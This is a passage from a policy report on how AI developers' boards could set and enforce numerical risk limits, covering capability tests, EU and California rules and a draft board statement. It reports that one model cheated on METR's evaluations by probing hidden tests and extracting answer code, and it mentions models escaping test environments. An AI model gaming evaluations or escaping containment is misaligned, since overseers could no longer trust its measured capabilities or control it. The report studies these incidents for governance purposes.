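| Model's score on the hacking test | Extra successes per 100 helped attempts (guess) | Test attacks to block, with 10,000 attempts a year | Test attacks to block, with 100,000 attempts a year |
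|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | No minimum | 95% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 2 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 10 | 99% | 99.9% |

For the model that scores 60%, a tenfold error in one guess cuts the failures allowed in 1,000 test attacks from 50 to five. With 1,000 attempts a year, the model would need no safeguards. Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in the damage per attack or the model's usefulness would change that limit just as much. All four guesses can be wrong in the same direction.

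The calculation also assumes that attackers try once. If the safeguards stop 90% of tries and an attacker makes ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer worried about persistent attackers would have to measure how often a determined person succeeds within, say, a week, instead of how often a single try succeeds.

The inputs would be much worse for biological weapons. Attempts are rare, the damage could range from nothing to a pandemic, and there is no record for estimating how much a model helps an attacker. The resulting risk estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

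Even so, the exercise gives a board a useful assumption to vote on, the number of attempts. Under the rule suggested by Silicon Valley Bank's failure, directors would have to approve that assumption along with an observation that would prove it wrong. If the company's monitoring found 30,000 serious attempts in the first three months after release, the safeguards would be too weak by the board's own reasoning, whatever they scored before launch.

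### The case for describing abilities in words

Many developers avoid this arithmetic, and they have a reasonable case. Safety frameworks have to prepare for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged", as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts it (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), and AI developers have no record comparable to aviation's history of crashes. An expert in biology can judge whether a model gives a novice serious help with a pathogen without knowing how many terrorists would use it. A threshold based on ability therefore avoids unknown inputs and the false impression of precision they create. Even Campos and colleagues concede that linking abilities to quantities of harm remains challenging.

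They reply that a developer who avoids the number still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders cannot tell what that level is. A capability threshold is a good trigger for asking how much risk remains, and the two methods can be combined. In the example, the score on the hacking test serves the same purpose as OpenAI's High threshold, and the tolerated damage determines how strong the safeguards must be.

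### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI, scored twelve published frameworks to see how far companies had gone in this direction. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

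Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, because the frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A framework that combined the best practice from any company on each criterion would score 54%.

The typical company fell furthest short of best practice in governance, where a framework combining the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's. These gaps are easier to close than the one on tolerance, because banks have long had risk officers and auditors, and a board can appoint them without first estimating how many people will attack a model.

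Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, which may differ from what companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also used SaferAI's method as the standard, so a company that rejects the method would score badly. Some of the frameworks have changed since, including Anthropic's and xAI's. The finding on tolerance probably does not depend much on the scoring scheme, because Campos and colleagues had also found no developer that explicitly set a tolerance.

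### Whose tolerance

The $20 million in the example was a choice, and a company's directors are not obviously the right people to make it. A bank's limits mainly protect its own capital. Others suffer if the limits fail, as the FDIC's insurance fund did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but the bank's shareholders lose their money first. Its directors answer to those shareholders, so they have a strong reason to set the limits carefully.

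The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may have no connection with the company whose model helped cause it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $500 million a year because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Directors who considered only the shareholders would accept far more risk than the people exposed to it would, and a limit based on the company's risk capacity would have the same problem.

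Campos and colleagues therefore think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. For AI, lawmakers have already influenced how bad an event must be to count. In August 2025 xAI concentrated on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By December it had adopted the definition in a new California law, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured but doesn't set how likely such an event may be.

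Until a regulator sets the probability, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own risk tolerance after consulting the public and any regulators who can advise them, and to justify any large departure from what other dangerous industries accept. The board would still be choosing for people who cannot dismiss it, but those people could at least see the figure and object to it.

One company's limit also covers only the risk from its own models. If society would accept $20 million of extra damage a year from all AI models, and five developers each set their own limit at $20 million, the total could reach $100 million without any developer exceeding its limit. A board could deal with this by stating the total it thinks society would accept and the share it is claiming, so that a regulator or a rival could add up the claims.

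## How precisely capability can be measured

When a director checks a model against a numerical limit, the model's score is less certain than the limit. Tests of AI ability are only a few years old, and a new model can be too strong for a test that worked on the last one. A board that sets a limit therefore also has to decide what managers should do when they can't tell from the test which side of the limit a model is on.

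### METR's time horizon

A widely used measure of what a model can do without help is METR's 50% time horizon. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a human expert takes on each of a large set of software tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × ln(t)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the results. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. If b were 1 and the horizon were eight hours, the model would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not show how long the model itself can keep working.

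Suppose a board wants early warning that a model could take over much of the company's research, and sets a limit of 24 hours, about three working days for a person.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

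| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – | Over |

The model and its attempts were the same in all three rows. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, the ones that show where a strong model starts to fail.

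METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is a reasonable judgement from the evidence, but a board with a 24-hour limit could not have checked it against the limit. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

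The standard method of counting cheating as failure makes sense for comparing models, since a model that cheats has not done the task. But it is lenient when used to enforce a limit on danger, because the more a model cheats, the less capable it appears. A model that can find and exploit faults in a test environment has shown an ability that a board would want to know about. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so staff could unintentionally change the result.

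### Errors at the top of the scale

METR's estimates were more precise for weaker models. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. David Rein, who works at METR, stressed on Twitter that the noise in these figures is extreme.

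The human times are uncertain too. A blogger reanalysed METR's data in November to allow for tasks that few or no people had completed (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*). The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That could raise Sol's 11.3 hours to 26, which is over the limit even by the standard method. This is one person's analysis, with code written mostly by AI, but METR's published intervals do treat the human times as exact.

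The same multiple of time can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so a limit set at twice the latest model's horizon allows more progress at some points on the scale than at others.

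A long horizon may also be a poor guide to how well a model does work inside a company. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their researchers' use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The gap suggests that a 24-hour limit would give warning of automated research too early. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in worked, and success is also easy to check in METR's tasks.

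METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It wrote in the full title of its post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should help to find the limit of a strong model's capability. People have to judge the answers to the open-ended tasks, so scores on them will depend partly on the judges.

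### A laboratory trial with novices

For biology, the most direct test is to give beginners a model and see what they can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

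The main measure was how many novices completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut novices' success rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed also overestimated them. With the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% reliability they had aimed for would take about 350 people in each group.

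Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

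OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021. The trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to testing this directly, because its baseline, the internet without AI, is a fair stand-in for those tools. But whether the results meet the threshold depends on how "meaningful" is read. A reader who takes it to mean finishing the whole sequence would find no help, while one who counts progress through the steps would find some. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful.

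If a board defined the word as doubling novices' success on a named set of tasks, the estimate of 1.4 would be under the limit, but the upper end of its range would be over the limit. The definition would at least stop staff from choosing the measure after seeing the results.

The trial was also slow. It ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6, several versions newer than any Claude model in the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practised users may do better. A board could use such a trial to check whether its quicker tests are predictive, but could not wait for one before each release.

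### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the counting rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra still scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to none.

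Many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model had taken the test in the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake too. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies. But an attacker would use whichever set-up works best, so a limit on a dangerous ability should apply to the highest score testers can obtain.

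### Rules to fix before the test

A board can't remove these errors, but it can decide in advance whether it would rather overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. The most cautious simple rule is to use the upper end of the interval, treating a model as over the limit if its true ability could plausibly be. Another is to keep a safety margin by acting when the estimate reaches some fraction of the limit.

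The table shows how often each rule would flag a model if errors followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale and were as large as in Sol's result of 11.3 hours, where the upper end was about 3.5 times the estimate. The margin is the factor of 2.3 from the reanalysis, which puts the line at 10.4 hours.

| True time horizon | Flagged if the estimate is over 24 hours | Flagged if the estimate is over 10.4 hours | Flagged if the upper end is over 24 hours |
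|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2% | 20% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 14% | 59% | 81% |
| 24 hours | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 48 hours | 86% | 99% | Over 99% |

If managers ignored measurement error, they would pass one in seven models whose true capability was twice the limit. Using the upper end of the estimated range would nearly eliminate that risk, but it would wrongly flag four in five models at half the limit. Under this second rule, Opus 4.6 and Sol would have exceeded the limit, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not have.

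If horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart showed, a margin of 2.3 brings the limit forward by nearly five months, and the upper-end rule brings it forward by about seven. Staff can shorten the seven months by testing more, because a narrower interval has a lower upper end. More testing doesn't change a fixed margin, but a fixed margin also doesn't depend on who calculates the interval, and the intervals for Sol differed enormously with the counting rule.

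A limit that names the test version keeps its meaning when the tasks change. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR accepted that it was now measuring a slightly different quantity. A limit that says only "24 hours on METR's test" would therefore change meaning with the tasks. But a limit tied to one version becomes less useful as models improve, since a strong enough model will solve nearly everything in that version. Staff would then have to run the old and new versions together until the board approved a new figure, which takes testing time and could delay a launch. Such a limit rarely causes false alarms unless the old test has become too easy to distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one.

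OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the rule that a company treats a threshold as crossed when it "cannot rule out" a crossing. The rule works even where there is no number, but it becomes more burdensome as models improve. Once a test can no longer measure the limit of a model's ability, staff can't rule out much with it, and every new model counts as over the threshold until somebody builds a better test. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the company must do in response, since extra filters are a far smaller burden than a halt.

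A board can therefore attach a cheap response to a cautious trigger and an expensive one to stronger evidence, much as some of the card banks used amber and red lines:

Before testing, the chief risk officer records the test version, the set-up and how staff will count cheating. If the upper end of the result's uncertainty range is over the limit, the model must have the stricter safeguards. If the estimate itself is over the limit, the release also waits for a vote of the board's risk committee. Staff also report the results under every other way of counting cheating.

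If OpenAI had recorded METR's standard method under such a rule, Sol would have needed the stricter safeguards but no vote. If it had chosen to leave out the cheating, the directors would have voted. The choice of method would still matter a great deal, but staff would have made it before they knew which result would suit the launch.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's automated research threshold, which a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger, already runs into this problem. On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation of the company's internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

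Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look too large. Outsiders can't weigh these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

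According to the estimate, the pace has not quite doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Naam describes Anthropic as saying that it will get there soon. If Anthropic's board had told staff to act on the upper end, they would probably not have needed METR's figure, because the 1.7 from October, with an interval of similar width, would have had an upper end of about 2.5.

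## What laws and the White House accord ask of boards

A board could adopt all the rules suggested so far without any change in the law. But the European Union and California now require developers to write down how they judge severe risks, and in September 2026 six US companies promised the White House that board committees would oversee their safety controls. A board that wants standing criteria needs to know whether the company must write them before a release and what the directors themselves have to do.

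| Text | Status | Written risk criteria before a release? | What the board must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Yes | Oversee the process, through a committee or another independent body |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Yes | Nothing specific |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | No | Have an independent committee receive audit reports and see that problems are fixed |
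| OCC guidelines for large US banks | Supervisor's guidelines | Yes, as limits on risk | Approve the limits at least once a year |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale dangers such models can pose. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that decline must show in another way that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission does not list Meta as a signatory.

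A developer that signs must write a Safety and Security Framework. For each systemic risk, the Framework normally divides models' abilities into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must justify the tiers, describe the safeguards each would require, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. It must obtain all internal approvals for the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale.

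The developer must also apply a safety margin that allows for testers failing to draw out everything a model can do, abilities improving after the test, and people getting around safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin. A board would probably satisfy this rule if it treated a model as over the limit whenever the upper end of its test result was over. It might also satisfy the rule with a much smaller margin if it explained why.

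If the developer cannot show that the risks are acceptable, it may not go ahead with development, internal use or sale. It must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Each developer defines "acceptable" for itself, which weakens the rule, but it has to defend its definition to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models.

Some published frameworks seem to fall short of this standard. xAI's framework of June 2026 mentions tiers and margins but gives no values for them. OpenAI has not worked out tiers for harmful manipulation, one of four risks for which the Code requires them. Outsiders cannot be sure that either company is breaking its commitment, because the AI Office receives the full Framework and the public may get only a summary.

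Before a release, the developer also gives the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation, and how the developer decided to proceed. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the explanation, for example by giving it new tools, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the change. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. A rule like this would cover many changes between releases that a count of new models misses.

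The Code is less clear about late changes to the criteria. A developer must explain each update to its Framework in a changelog and send the new text to the AI Office within five business days of approval. But the two-week rule may apply only to the first version of the Framework. If so, the Code might allow a change like Anthropic's in May 2026, when the company reworded its threshold for novel weapons two days before publishing the system card for a new model.

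### Who holds which responsibility

Samwald and colleagues describe four responsibilities and a standard way to assign them. A company that follows this assignment to the extent its risks require is presumed to comply. The last column lists the nearest equivalent roles at banks.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the standard arrangement | Nearest role in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
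| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products | Heads of business units |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products | Chief risk officer |
| Checking that the arrangement works | Head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |

Most of the developers Stelling and colleagues scored had not described these roles in their frameworks. The rule separating risk monitoring from research is probably the most useful, because it gives directors information from someone who has no stake in a launch.

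The directors' task is oversight. Samwald and colleagues define a "confirmed" Framework as one that has the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. If those procedures give the decision to the chief executive, the board need not vote. Board approval comes up in a provision for small companies, which lets directors without an audit department check the arrangement by, for instance, approving the yearly assessment of the Framework. That vote covers whether the Framework works and whether staff have followed it, not how much risk to accept.

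### What the Commission has enforced

Developers of these models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, that is €600 million. According to a European Commission help page, the Commission still prefers to discuss technical problems with the developer first.

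Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the riskiest models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release, but she did not mention boards.

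On 6 November the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, asking how many times models had escaped from test environments and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She also said that developers did not always know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. If she is right, a board that relies on management's reports also lacks an overall picture.

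Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, says the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". The Commission has not yet publicly tested whether any company's risk criteria meet the Code's standard.

The Commission may also have to show that the law applies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Directors of a company that signed the Code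 can take little comfort from the lawyers' argument, because the company has promised to apply its criteria during development too.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*), and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

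Such a company must publish a safety framework that describes its safeguards and its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* adds that the framework must cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

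At each release, the developer publishes a report that also covers whether the model reached any of the thresholds, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that a substantially modified model needs a report too. For models that stay inside the company, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

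The framework must document the company's governance structures, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, but the company decides what those structures are. A framework can meet this requirement whether it leaves every decision to the chief executive or requires a board vote.

For a board, the most consequential requirement is that the company comply with its own framework. An executive who ignores a published limit may therefore put the company in breach of state law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut this maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. They also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

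This gives written limits some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A prosecutor could easily show that a model scored 72% against a limit of 50%, but would find it much harder to show that executives failed to make "an overall judgment", the wording xAI has used since June 2026. xAI dropped its numerical limits after the law took effect, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

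New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text fills about a page and describes four layers of control:

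1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that staff fix the problems they find.

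Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no agency supervises it and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

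The accord contains no risk criteria and does not require companies to write any. The controls are supposed to ensure that the technology operates "as intended", but the signatories did not say who decides what a company intends. If a company intends to release a model that is very good at hacking but has strong filters, its controls can work perfectly while the risk rises. Directors would learn that the filters worked without having considered whether the model should be on sale.

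On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls on model alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
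| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The wording on the committee is weaker than the rest, since the companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting. The dates are also in an awkward order, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. The auditor might spend that month advising on the standards, but helping to write them would make it less independent when checking them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still described the accord as nonbinding the next day.

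OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees before the accord, so the fourth layer may change little at either company. Their directors could get more out of the third layer by choosing the auditor themselves and receiving the findings before management edits them.

### What an outside auditor can check

The signatories did not set auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods, and they did not promise to publish the results, as the National Law Review points out. The government will not appoint a common auditor either, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to work out standards together.

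Critics worry most that each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Listed companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those firms work to published standards, and in the United States a regulator inspects their work. An AI evaluator has neither constraint, and it could lose its next contract by writing a critical report. A board committee could reduce this pressure by hiring the auditor for a fixed term of several years that management cannot end.

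Even an independent auditor needs a standard to measure against. If the board has approved a rule that a model's filter must stop at least 950 of 1,000 test attacks, the auditor can write new attacks, run them and report that the filter stopped 930. If the rule is only that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk, the auditor can check that staff wrote a report and that the right people signed it. The auditor can still call the safeguards weak, but management can answer that its judgment differs, and directors then have to choose between two experts on a question they have never discussed.

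Banks have had this problem with limits that had little effect. Credit Suisse would have done well in an audit of whether it produced its breach reports, since its reports on Archegos appeared regularly for months.

### Directors who receive a bad report

Supporters of audits argue that directors who receive a written finding can no longer say they did not know. US company law gives this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have accepted since the Caremark case of 1996 that directors can be liable for failures of oversight. Shareholders have to show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak,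 because the board allegedly had no system for receiving reports on food safety.

A committee like the one the accord describes would protect directors from the first type of claim, since the company would have a reporting system. It would make the second type easier to bring, because an audit report is a dated record of the warning. Directors who did nothing for six months after being told that testers could reach the internet from an isolated environment would have a poor defence if a model then attacked another company.

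Such a claim probably would not go far. Shareholders must show bad faith, so a committee that discusses a finding and chooses a weak remedy is usually safe. Courts have also been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring broken laws than for misjudging business risks. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses, although the plaintiffs pointed to many public warnings. The accord is not law, so an unresolved finding under it could count as a business risk. The claim would be stronger if the same finding showed that the company had broken its published framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal.

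These suits also recover the company's losses, not those of the people a model has harmed. If reports create liability, managers and their lawyers may prefer auditors who write cautiously or deliver bad news orally. The duty is probably strong enough to make directors read a report and record a response in the minutes, but it does not require them to decide in advance how much risk they would accept.

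### Approving the limits themselves

The EU Code, SB 53 and the accord do not require directors of AI developers to approve their company's risk limits, although directors of large US banks must do so.

The arguments for leaving this to the companies support flexibility about which body votes and how closely it studies the detail, but they are not reasons to give the executives who want to launch a model the final say on how dangerous it may be. Alphabet's directors oversee advertising, cloud computing and much else besides Google's AI models, and may add little to a debate on tiers for virology. Anthropic has a trust that could do some of the work, and the Code allows for independent bodies of that kind. The OCC itself has proposed freeing most banks from its guidelines.

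A board can fill the gap by writing its own role into the company's framework:

> The board's risk committee approves this framework. The committee must vote on any change to a risk tier, an acceptance criterion or a safety margin before it takes effect. The outside auditor reports directly to the committee on whether each limit was met.

The first two sentences would make a voluntary choice enforceable by outsiders. Under the EU Code, the approval process is part of the Framework that the AI Office receives, so the Office could ask for proof that the vote took place. In California, a developer that published the rule and then changed a threshold without a vote would have failed to comply with its own framework. The drawback is that an urgent change would have to wait for the committee to meet. The committee could let the chief risk officer tighten a limit immediately and vote on the change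 afterwards, since the danger of skipping the vote comes almost entirely from loosening limits.

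## A draft board statement tested on four decisions of 2026

The drafting rules from banks, nuclear plants and device makers fit on one page. The statement below was written for this report as an illustration, using an invented AI developer. No company has adopted it, and its numbers are there to illustrate how such a statement would work, not to recommend how much risk to accept.

### The draft

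| Clause | Text | Case it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risks | This statement covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and models that act outside their instructions. If a release could cause another kind of severe harm, the board's risk committee decides. | The nuclear rule on new types of accident |
| 2. Managers may proceed | Managers may release a model if every result is under its limit with the safety margin added. | Fibresolve's second version |
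| 3. Managers may proceed and must report | If a result is over its limit only because of the margin, managers may release the model with the safeguards of the strongest approved model. They must tell the committee's chair within 24 hours. | The amber lines at the card banks |
| 4. The board decides | The committee votes before release if a result is over its limit without the margin, or if staff cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold no approved model has reached. Managers may hold back a model without asking. | Anthropic's decision on weapons safeguards in May 2025 |
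| 5. Safety margin | The margin is the upper end of the 95% interval. Before testing, the chief risk officer records the set-up, the number of attempts and how staff will count cheating. | METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 6. Changing a test | The chief risk officer may make a test stricter at once. Only the committee may ease or replace one, after seeing the old and new results together. | JPMorgan's new risk model |
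| 7. Breach | If a model on sale goes over a limit, nobody may give it new customers, tools or features. The chair receives the figures within 24 hours, and the committee votes within 72 hours on whether the model stays on sale. | Credit Suisse and Archegos |
| 8. Expiry | This statement expires on 30 June 2027. Until the board renews it, every release goes to the committee. | OpenAI's 2025 framework, still in use after the company began rewriting it |

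An annex gives the test and limit for each danger. The same limits separate all three classes of release.

| Danger | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
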